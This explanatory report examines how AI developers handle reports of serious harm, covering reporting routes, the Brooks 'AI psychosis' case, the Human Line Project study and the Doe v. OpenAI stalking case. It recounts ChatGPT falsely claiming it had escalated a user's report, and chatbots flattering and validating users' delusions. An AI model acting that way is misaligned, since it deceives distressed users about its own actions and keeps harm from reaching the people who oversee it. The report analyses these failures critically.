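# How AI developers should receive, answer and remedy reports of serious harm

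## What a harm report is and where it can be sent today

A harm report is a message telling the developer of an AI system that the system has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to a person. Developers include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs answer questions in ordinary language, and people consult them about homework, illnesses and marriages. They have so many users that even a very rare failure affects a lot of people. ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

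*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI risk, the probability that something will go wrong, from AI harm, a setback that somebody has suffered. Most AI rules deal with risk. Pi and Proctor (2025) argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that such rules set out what companies should check in advance but do too little for people who get hurt anyway. They do credit the final version of the EU's AI Act with adding a right to complain to a regulator. A harm report can concern either risk or harm, since it may warn of an injury that has not happened yet.

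A harm report is any message to the developer that reports harm, whatever channel it comes through. It may be a lawyer's letter, or two lines typed under a thumbs-down button among thousands of complaints about slow answers. Many people tell strangers online instead. Rowe and colleagues collected 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. That count is rough, because they chose the 1,000 forums where such posts were most concentrated and included fears as well as injuries. When they checked a sample of 50 posts their filter had flagged, about three in ten were off topic.

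### Who reports

The reporter is whoever sends the harm report. There are four kinds of reporter, and an invented example of each shows how their situations differ.

Reports of serious harm can come from users, their relatives, people harmed by someone else's use, and researchers. A user with diabetes asks a chatbot how much insulin to take before a long run, follows the answer, and writes to the company from a hospital bed. A father opens his daughter's laptop and finds four months of conversation about how to stop eating. A former pupil has made nude pictures of a teacher with an image generator and is sending them round the school. A researcher poses as a 13-year-old in fifty test conversations and in nine of them receives advice on hiding self-harm.

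The woman with diabetes has an account and a transcript. The father has a transcript only while the laptop stays unlocked. The teacher has the pictures but no account, doesn't know what the former pupil typed, and may not be sure which company's product he used, especially if it was an app built on another company's model. The researcher has excellent records but can't point to a victim. A developer that accepts reports only through buttons inside its product will hear mostly from people like the woman with diabetes. Rowe and colleagues similarly note that complaint logs can miss harms because the effects of AI reach well beyond its direct users.

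### What happens to a report

A proper process for handling harm reports has six stages: intake, triage, investigation, remedy, appeal and learning. The appeal stage is needed only when the reporter disputes the decision. The father's report can illustrate the process.

At intake, the company records his message and gives him a way to refer to it later. He probably also gets an acknowledgement, an often automatic reply that confirms only that the report has arrived. Staff then triage reports, sorting them by severity and urgency so that they handle the worst first. His daughter is still not eating, so his report goes ahead of an equally serious one where the danger has passed.

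To investigate a report, staff retrieve the conversations, identify which version of the model produced them, check whether any safety filter flagged them, and look for other users who got similar answers. They also have to decide how much they may tell a man who is not the account holder.

The remedy is what the company does for the person harmed, such as stopping the harm, correcting a record, apologising or paying compensation. Pi and Proctor, drawing on the UN human rights office, list restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition as forms of remedy. At this point the father should get a substantive reply stating what the company decided about his report and why.

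The next stage is an appeal, which he can make if he thinks the decision is wrong. Someone who did not make that decision reviews the case and can change the outcome.

He may never see the learning stage, in which the company repairs the fault and turns the conversation into a regression test. Engineers rerun this test on each new model to check whether the failure has returned.

Redress is the whole route from a report to a remedy, including appeal. Pi and Proctor describe it from the claimant's side in four steps: starting the process, choosing where to take the complaint, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. They add that people don't always follow these steps in order. The same is true inside a company, where new evidence on appeal can reopen an investigation. They also insist that collecting reports is not enough. Unless incident reports are linked to remedy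 and prevention, they help analysts but not the people who were harmed.

### Why removal is a poor model for chatbots

On social networks, a user reports a post by pressing a button beside it, and a moderator checks the post against the rules, then removes it or leaves it up. The post has an address, so everyone involved can look at the same thing. Removing it at least stops more people from seeing it.

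Little of this carries over to a chatbot. The conversation is private, so a relative or a target usually has nothing to link to. Often there is also nothing useful to take down. The woman with diabetes has already read the answer and acted on it, and deleting it now would only destroy the evidence. Sometimes no single message breaks a rule, and the problem is how the messages gradually changed over four months.

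Chance can also hide a problem, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model gives the dangerous insulin answer once in 50 tries. An investigator who repeats the question ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 149 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once, assuming the company hasn't changed the model. A failure to reproduce the problem is therefore very weak evidence that there is no problem. Yet if 100,000 people ask that question in a year, about 2,000 of them get the dangerous answer.

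Those 2,000 people are the main reason to look beyond the individual output. The fault may lie in the model's training, instructions or filters, and taking down one transcript changes none of these.

Removal does suit part of what these companies do. Users publish conversations through shared links, build custom chatbots for others to use, and post generated pictures. Each of these has an address where other people can see or use it, and the developers' reporting routes fit this material best.

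### The routes that developers offer

The table below draws on the companies' help pages. The OpenAI pages are *Report Content*, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, the EU page already mentioned and a general guide to reporting in its products. The Anthropic page is *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. The Google pages are *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* and a page for people who appear in AI-made pictures.

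| Route | Who can use it | What the company promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thumbs-down button, then "Safety or Legal concern" | The person in the conversation | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI: report button on a shared conversation | Anyone, without signing in | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI: web form | No stated rule on accounts | An acknowledgement; no deadline |
| OpenAI: support chatbot, with a phone line as an alternative | Users; the chatbot is the official EU contact point | An aim to respond in a "timely" way; no deadline |
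| Anthropic: safety email address | Anyone with email | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic: web forms, and a report button on shared chats | Users and members of the public | Nothing stated |
| Google: rating buttons and problem reports in Gemini | Signed-in users only | Nothing stated |
| Google: "Report legal issue" under a Gemini answer | The person with the answer on screen | Nothing stated |
| Google: complaint about one's likeness | Adults with a personal Google account who pass a selfie check | A confirmation; no updates |

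None of these routes has a deadline. OpenAI's web form promises the reporter only a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI acts because of a policy violation, it says it will notify the "content owner". In the teacher's case, that could well be the former pupil, so he would learn the outcome and she might not. The form also asks for the content's web addresses and, where possible, the specific law it breaks, which suits a public page much better than a private conversation. In practice, OpenAI may do even less than it promises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small test of the form in 2025.

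OpenAI's contact point for EU users is a chatbot, and people who write in another language get their answer in English. ChatGPT may also direct a user in distress to a crisis line. OpenAI warns that crisis-line staff cannot file tickets with the company or pass on feedback, so a user who tells them what ChatGPT did has not reported it to OpenAI.

Anthropic is the most open of the three about who may write. Besides the forms, it has a thumbs-down button, according to the copy of its usage policy on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. It has also listed the safety address among the inboxes it monitors. But it asks people who email about safety to give enough detail for staff to replicate the issue, which a researcher can do but the father probably can't. Given the arithmetic above, neither he nor the staff should conclude much from a failed attempt. Anthropic also reserves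 the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones. That is a reasonable defence against abuse, although a frightened person who writes five times about the same danger could be mistaken for a nuisance.

Google says that specially trained teams review Gemini feedback and that the company uses it to make the product safer. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the sender's account, which protects privacy but presumably makes it hard to reply to the sender. The likeness complaint is the only route in the table made for people whom a user has targeted. The complainant must be at least 18 and must submit a selfie showing that she is the person in the picture. The teacher could therefore use it, but a 15-year-old pupil in the same position could not, and her mother can't pass the selfie check for her. Google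 may restrict the offender's account if it upholds the complaint, but it does not treat the complaint as a removal request. It sends people who want something removed to its general legal reporting tools, for which it does have a page on how to appeal.

Meta and xAI differ because their chatbots operate partly inside social networks. When xAI's Grok replies publicly on X, the reply is a post, and readers can report it as one. Meta AI is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, whose reporting menus were developed around posts, accounts and messages between people. A private conversation with either chatbot raises the same difficulties as one with ChatGPT.

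### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, became popular with teenagers. The app has a reporting function, which Internet Matters, an online safety charity, advises parents to find with their child. According to ConductAtlas, the overview page of the company's Safety Center mentions reporting but doesn't explain how the company handles a report.

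Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained better information by using its legal powers to question Character.AI. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025. In those three months, Character.AI confirmed breaches of its terms worldwide in 3,164 user reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. When users reported images of these kinds, the company removed the content and banned the account, as social media platforms do. The figures cover only reports that the company upheld, so they don't show how many it received or how many reporters got a reply.

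Character.ai has faced lawsuits from families who said that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It settled several of these early in 2026. On 12 October it announced, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), that it had entered Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or selling a company under a court's supervision, but the service kept running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a firm named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million and plans to keep it open. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

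*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale before the auction because of what children had told the chatbots in private. Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects the children's privacy but makes an unanswered harm report harder for a family to pursue, because the child's conversations are the evidence and the new owner will not have them. Compensation is also harder to get, because an American bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with money claims have to bring them into the bankruptcy case.

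### A yardstick for complaint procedures

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain a standard for judging arrangements like these. They are not binding law. Principle 31 gives eight criteria for an effective complaint procedure outside the courts:

- *Legitimate*: the people it serves have reason to trust it, and somebody answers for its fairness.
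- *Accessible*: those people know that it exists, and anyone who faces an obstacle, such as language, age or fear of reprisal, gets help.
- *Predictable*: the steps are clear and public, with a rough time for each, and people know what outcomes are possible.
- *Equitable*: the complainant can get the information, advice and expertise needed to take part on fair terms. With a chatbot, the company usually holds the logs and all of the technical knowledge.
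- *Transparent*: the company keeps the complainant informed of progress, and tells the public enough about the procedure's results to justify confidence in it.
- *Rights-compatible*: outcomes and remedies respect internationally recognised human rights.
- *A source of continuous learning*: the company uses what complaints teach it to improve the procedure and prevent further harm.
- *Based on engagement and dialogue*: the company consults the people who may need the procedure about its design and performance, and tries to settle complaints by talking with them. This criterion applies only to procedures that companies run or take part in themselves.

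The routes in the table do badly on predictability because none of them gives a timeframe for any step. Access is also uneven, since an adult with an account can always send a report, while a child who appears in someone else's picture may have to search for a way to send one.

None of the eight criteria covers urgency. A procedure could meet them all and still take reports strictly in order of arrival, leaving the father's message behind a week of less serious complaints. He needs the rule in Principle 24 of the same document, under which a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair.

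## ChatGPT users who reported delusions in 2025

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, believed that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT had told him this, and also that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and he broke free of these beliefs with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. Journalists call such episodes "AI psychosis" or "chatbot psychosis", though neither term is a medical diagnosis. The episodes usually involve a delusion, which is a false belief that someone holds despite strong evidence against it, and a chatbot that agrees with the belief or adds to it.

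Brooks's attempts to report what had happened are unusually well documented because he let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, study his transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the conversations and the emails that followed.

### The report that ChatGPT never sent

When Brooks realised what had been going on, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about it immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether this was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of his report, and ChatGPT answered that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity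 incident".

ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot produces text that fits the conversation, and customers who demand escalation are usually told "I am escalating this."

The false promise can stop people from making a real report. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has already alerted OpenAI has little reason to look for a form or an email address. Brooks kept trying only because he didn't trust the answer. Nobody knows how many others trusted it, and the company's count of incoming reports cannot include people who never filed one. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. He had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

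People in distress may also be the least likely to doubt such a promise. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that acute distress makes people readier to accept new information as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. They note that a therapist normally explains at the start what the service can do and where a client can turn if it goes badly. Chatbot users get no such introduction, and the paper proposes, among other things, that chatbots used for mental health support should have clear routes of recourse. It doesn't test any such route.

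Adler suggests a simpler remedy for the false promise, which is to give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. This takes little effort compared with most AI safety work, since engineers can write a few hundred versions of "report this to OpenAI" and check whether each answer points to a route that exists. A company could also make the promise true by building a reporting function that the chatbot can use, but it would then need staff to read the reports.

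### Three replies from support

Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said that it had severely affected him psychologically and that others might be harmed before they could step away. He explained that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency and other government bodies about security holes. He offered the full transcripts.

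This was about as good as a harm report can be. The user described the type of harm, its severity and the risk to others. He was also the account holder, so OpenAI could have shown him his own data without difficulty. With the transcripts, investigators would not have needed to reproduce the behaviour.

After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, Brooks got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered about him. He asked whether the team had read his email. "This is a serious report of psychological harm," he wrote, and he asked them to escalate it to the trust and safety team or the legal team. The second reply explained in general terms that chatbots can hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and advised him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI again did not engage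 with the details. After several emails, he had no sign that his report had reached anyone who could change anything.

He wrote repeatedly and got answers, but never a substantive one. A support department that judges itself by response times could still have recorded his case as a success. To detect this failure, someone has to read a sample of replies alongside the messages they were meant to answer.

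Adler notes, with some sympathy for OpenAI, that many support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis and that the company receives an enormous volume of questions. Both points are fair, but a support worker only had to recognise that Brooks's message was not a question about settings and pass it on, as he had explicitly asked. That did not require treating him or judging his state of mind. OpenAI now describes support as a design problem. "Support isn't a volume challenge," it writes in an account of its support operation, which it wants to turn into an "AI operating model" that improves with every interaction. Better software could sort messages faster than people do, but OpenAI would still need somewhere to send a message like Brooks's, and it isn't clear that it had such a place in May 2025.

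### What OpenAI's own classifiers found

Adler also tested whether OpenAI could have noticed the problem without Brooks reporting it. He ran Brooks's transcript through safety classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a message has a certain property, such as flattery. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released them for anyone to use. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages they scored for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

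These figures are high, but they come from a single conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly. They don't show how often the classifiers would also flag harmless conversations. For example, a chatbot may agree with nearly everything while helping someone plan a birthday party, without doing any harm.

The false alarms become a serious problem when a company searches all its conversations. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught 99% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 554,000 people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

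A flag from the classifier is more likely to be correct when the user has also reported harm. If half of the people who write to support about severe psychological harm have such signs, the same classifier would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged one of them. (The performance figures are invented, and real classifiers are probably worse.) Running the tool on Brooks's account after his first email would have been far more informative than running it on everybody, and would have cost almost nothing. A flag could have prompted a busy support worker to stop and read what he had sent.

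### What the company knew by then

In March 2025, two months before Brooks's episode, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it knew them better than any human did and believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that this brought the new behaviour to the company's attention. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times article that reported these events, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

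The emails are a problem for any theory of complaint handling because they didn't look like complaints. The writers were thrilled, and people in the middle of a delusion often don't think anything is wrong. Software that looked for anger or fear would have classed the emails as fan mail, and a form asking "What harm did you suffer?" would have put the senders off. The company noticed the emails because they reached its chief executive, who found them odd. Brooks knew something was wrong and told the support team, which gave him advice on personalisation.

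OpenAI had a team that investigated abuse of its products, looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

This lack of a category probably did more damage than any individual reply. An organisation with no name for a type of harm has no queue for reports of it and nobody assigned to count them. Ten similar messages can reach ten employees without any of them noticing a pattern. Even a support worker who understood Brooks would have had to guess where to send his report.

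The harm was not unimaginable, either. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (The people who were already worst off may of course have used it most.)

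The researchers published those results in March 2025, the same month as the emails. They suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. But some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the suggestion lapsed for months, according to the fuller text of the Times article that the MIT Media Lab carries. Doubts about one study are reasonable, but unfortunately the doubters don't seem to have weighed it together with the emails, which independently supported the same conclusion.

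The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Journalists can't tell from these cases how common such crises were or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. But they found the cases largely by listening to people who wanted to tell somebody, and the company could have done the same.

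### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people complained instead to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. WIRED obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT from the agency and described them in *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025). Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven alleged that ChatGPT had caused or reinforced delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. On 13 March 2025, around the time of the emails to Altman, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

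Several complainants said they turned to the FTC because they could not reach anybody at OpenAI. A company spokesperson replied that trained support staff assess messages for sensitive signs and escalate them when necessary, including to safety teams. The handling of Brooks's emails doesn't fit that description, though one case can't show how often escalation works.

These seven allegations are unverified, and they are very few compared with ChatGPT's user base. They are also very likely a small share of all such cases, because most people wouldn't think to complain to a federal agency about a chatbot. The FTC uses complaints to spot patterns and build cases against companies, but it doesn't resolve them individually, so the mother in Utah who warned it about her son's conversations could not get anyone there to look at them.

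### The 185 accounts at the Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the Human Line Project, a support group for people who had been through delusional spirals with chatbots. Its website has a form on which they or their relatives can describe what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses that arrived between August 2025 and February 2026. The Human Line Project removed identifying details and gave the researchers 237 responses. After the researchers discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, 185 accounts remained, 95 from the affected people and 90 from someone close to them. Clinicians working in pairs coded each account, and a third clinician settled disagreements.

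They judged that 102 of the accounts (55%) clearly described delusions, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the belief. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of all the accounts, which may simply reflect its market share. A third of the accounts mentioned the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four accounts, all from relatives or others close to the person, described a death by suicide.

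The researchers call their results "preliminary signal detection" and warn that these numbers don't measure how common such harm is or establish whether chatbots cause it. People chose to fill in a form for reporting harm, so the sample leaves out those who used a chatbot without harm. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis, and some people may already have been becoming ill and talked to a chatbot more as a result. In most accounts that gave a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. That fits the period of GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that an April update had made excessively flattering. But it also fits rising use of chatbots, and a form that opened in August was bound to attract recent cases. Two of the researchers declare unrelated research funding from OpenAI, and Brisson is also a co-author.

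For a company designing a reporting process, comparing first-hand accounts with those from relatives and others is more useful than looking at the totals. Loss of insight, where the person did not recognise the beliefs as a problem, appeared in about 60% of the accounts by relatives and others but only 22% of the first-hand ones. Social isolation appeared in 84% and 31% respectively, although part of that gap may come from the form, which asked relatives about isolation directly. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. Still, these differences are roughly what one would expect if people in the middle of an episode rarely report it and those around them do. Requiring a login or proof of account ownership would therefore shut out many of the reporters who can see the problem.

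The study's paired clinicians agreed only 71% of the time on whether an account described delusions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was a moderate 0.52. It was 0.74 for hospital admission and 0.92 for self-harm. If clinicians can't reliably recognise a delusion in a short written account, support staff can't either, and a company shouldn't ask them to. When triaging reports, support staff can ask whether the person has been in hospital, has stopped sleeping or has talked of suicide. These questions don't settle everything, since the clinicians' kappa for harm to others was only 0.27, perhaps because so few accounts mentioned it.

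Reports may also come late. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, follows Jim, a British sign-maker who entered a psychiatric facility in April 2025 after weeks of intense conversation with xAI's chatbot, Grok. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still. Nobody connected the conversations with his admission until months later, when Jim came across an article about Brisson's group. By April 2026 the group had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving chatbots from all the leading companies. A developer that deletes its records quickly, or accepts reports only about recent conversations, could not investigate a case like Jim's.

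### Companion apps and the blamed user

Some smaller companies handled complaints worse. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had long-running relationships with AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They held the interviews in November 2025, recruited participants from Reddit communities about AI companions and did not pay them. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI as well as ChatGPT and Claude.

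A few participants had tried to report harmful experiences. One described a Nomi.AI companion that developed a sexual fetish without any prompting. Neither contacting support nor trying other users' tricks helped, so the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The participant said that when other people raised such problems on the company's forums, the lead developer told them they must have said something to cause the behavior. A second participant complained to Replika and got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to jailbreak the app (trick it into breaking its rules). A third left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who posted legitimate problems.

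Companies are tempted to blame the user partly because users sometimes do steer chatbots into strange conversations and then object to the result. But the company can check its logs to see whether this happened, whereas the user can only protest. Accusing users without checking also discourages further reports.

One interviewee complained that when they discussed feelings with ChatGPT, a safety measure rerouted the conversation, changed the system's tone and displayed a badge. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said. The participant had filed a formal complaint with OpenAI under American disability law, and the company had not answered it after more than a month. Even if the measure protects others, a distressed person who feels punished for speaking may stop speaking, and the company needs to know if that happens.

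The researchers treated participants' accounts of their own experience as authoritative and did not try to verify them, and the companies' side is missing. The 20 participants were volunteers from enthusiasts' forums, and only a few described making complaints, so the interviews can't show how often complaints fail. They do show that other users wrote in and got nowhere, as Brooks did, and that this also happened at companies other than OpenAI.

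### What OpenAI has changed

Most of OpenAI's changes since then concern how ChatGPT behaves. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and in October it updated the model to recognise distress better. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also started searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and let parents get alerts if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. It retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

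Outside evidence suggests that the newer models are safer. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, simulated a vulnerable user whose conversation became steadily more delusional, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. GPT-4o consistently validated the delusions, while the later GPT-5.2 was consistently safe and grew safer as the conversation became more disturbing. That is an advance on the first GPT-5, which a Stanford psychiatrist had praised for its advice but found to miss harmful patterns over long exchanges. OpenAI has since reported that its safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, though readers can't tell from a relative gain alone how many unsafe replies remain.

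*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures in October 2026, around the time that OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use. A parent who relies on an alert and doesn't get one is in a similar position to a user who relies on ChatGPT's promise to escalate.

By April 2026, the Pulitzer Center investigation had counted at least 26 lawsuits and other reported cases in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had allegedly contributed to a death or to serious psychiatric harm. Some of the suits had settled and 14 were continuing. OpenAI has argued in court filings that users who suffered harm had breached its terms of service. Its spokesperson told The Observer that the company trains its models to "recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide users toward real-world support". Families cannot learn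 from a court defence or better training whether the company investigated their case, or what it found.

Changes in how OpenAI learns of problems are harder to assess. OpenAI now uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for faults in its models, including faults that users describe in the chat. If Brooks complained to ChatGPT today, such a system might well detect his complaint. This could greatly help OpenAI learn of problems, because users don't have to find the right form to report them. It is much less useful for redress unless someone also replies to the person who complained.

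People read some conversations too. OpenAI says that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team that can act on it, including by banning the account. In a statement about privacy, OpenAI describes a future in which automated systems do nearly all the detection and only serious misuse and critical risks may reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Its examples are threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. A man who has stopped sleeping because he thinks he must save the world might not fit any of these until very late.

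OpenAI stresses that the team reading users' chats is small, presumably to reassure users about their privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from late 2026, presents the team's size as the problem, describing "a tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of messages and "cannot keep up". One member, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

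Both views have some merit. Most people don't want strangers reading their conversations, and they may not realise how often this already happens. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive ones, to help improve the models. But privacy is a poor reason to leave a harm report unread when it comes from the user. Brooks had offered OpenAI his transcripts and asked someone to look at them.

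## A stalking victim's report to OpenAI, and when to warn others

Privacy is harder to handle when the person making the report is not the user. In November 2025 a woman identified in court papers as Jane Doe wrote to OpenAI about her former boyfriend. He was the user, so the conversations belonged to him. She sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, and the case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, made her emails and the company's answer public.

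Much of the story is still allegation. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) gives her lawyers' version, which no trial has tested. She had no access to the man's chat logs when she filed it, so she relied on documents he had sent her and on emails to OpenAI that he had copied her on. The emails are firmer evidence, and she attached several to the *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026).

The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT's help. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to get an outside opinion, he answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". She alleges that he then had ChatGPT write dozens of mock psychological assessments of her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%.

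### The account that OpenAI closed and reopened

On or about 28 August 2025, Doe alleges, OpenAI told the man that it had closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. The company refused the same day, after what it called a careful review, and told him it would consider no further appeals. The next day it wrote that it had closed the account incorrectly, apologised and restored it. (The dates are slightly uncertain, because the emailed receipt for his appeal is from 29 August.)

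Doe's lawyers present the reversal as plainly reckless, writing that a human reviewer reopened an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the titles come from a screenshot the man sent Doe around 25 September, four weeks after the reversal, so the conversations may not have existed when the reviewer looked. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that it refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnea suffocates unborn babies. A list of files that the man emailed to OpenAI supports this guess, since it includes a paper on that subject.

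So the weapons flag could have been a false alarm, perhaps set off by his writing about suffocation, and the reviewer could have been right to withdraw it. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal called the reinstatement hard to defend because a human had made the decision "with full information", but nobody outside OpenAI knows what information the reviewer had.

The man could still have been a danger to Doe. A reviewer who checks only whether a user is planning a massacre can correctly conclude that he isn't, but miss that he is stalking a woman. In a working process, the reviewer would check for other kinds of abuse before reopening an account, write down the reason for the decision, and keep both the flag and the reason on file. Doe has similarly asked the court to bar OpenAI from reversing safety flags "without documented review and justification".

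The man's own emails gave OpenAI another chance to notice. In one, he complained that he was still locked out and included a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. On 31 August an employee named Danica advised him to check that he was using the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He replied that he needed help very fast, that this was "a matter of life or death", and that he was writing scientific papers too quickly to read them. Support had given Brooks an answer similar to Danica's.

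Danica wrote from OpenAI's trust and safety address but signed as "OpenAI Support". People who write to that address probably assume a safety specialist will read their message, but evidently one doesn't always.

### What Doe told OpenAI in November

On 13 November 2025 the man emailed OpenAI with the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" and secretly copied Doe. She forwarded his message to three OpenAI addresses that day, copying addresses at the FBI and the San Francisco police. She named him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the false reports, and said that ChatGPT was increasing the volume of his harassment and making his behaviour more unpredictable. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data, and offered to talk immediately.

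Her notice did not describe an explicit threat of violence or mention the weapons flag, although he had copied her on emails about it. On its own, the notice described serious harassment but not an obvious emergency. But OpenAI also had the flag, the reversal, his frantic emails and the earlier link to a report about her. A search for his email address should have found all of this within minutes. The company should have sent her notice to a specialist the same day, because an apparently delusional man it had recently flagged for violence was fixated on the woman now asking for help.

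A support employee answered about 29 hours later. He called her report "extremely serious and troubling", said OpenAI was carefully reviewing it, and invited her to send more documents. He added that the company could not, for privacy reasons, discuss action against a particular user. His reply was kinder and more relevant than anything Brooks had received, but it was still only an acknowledgement, with no date for a decision. Doe alleges that she never heard from OpenAI again.

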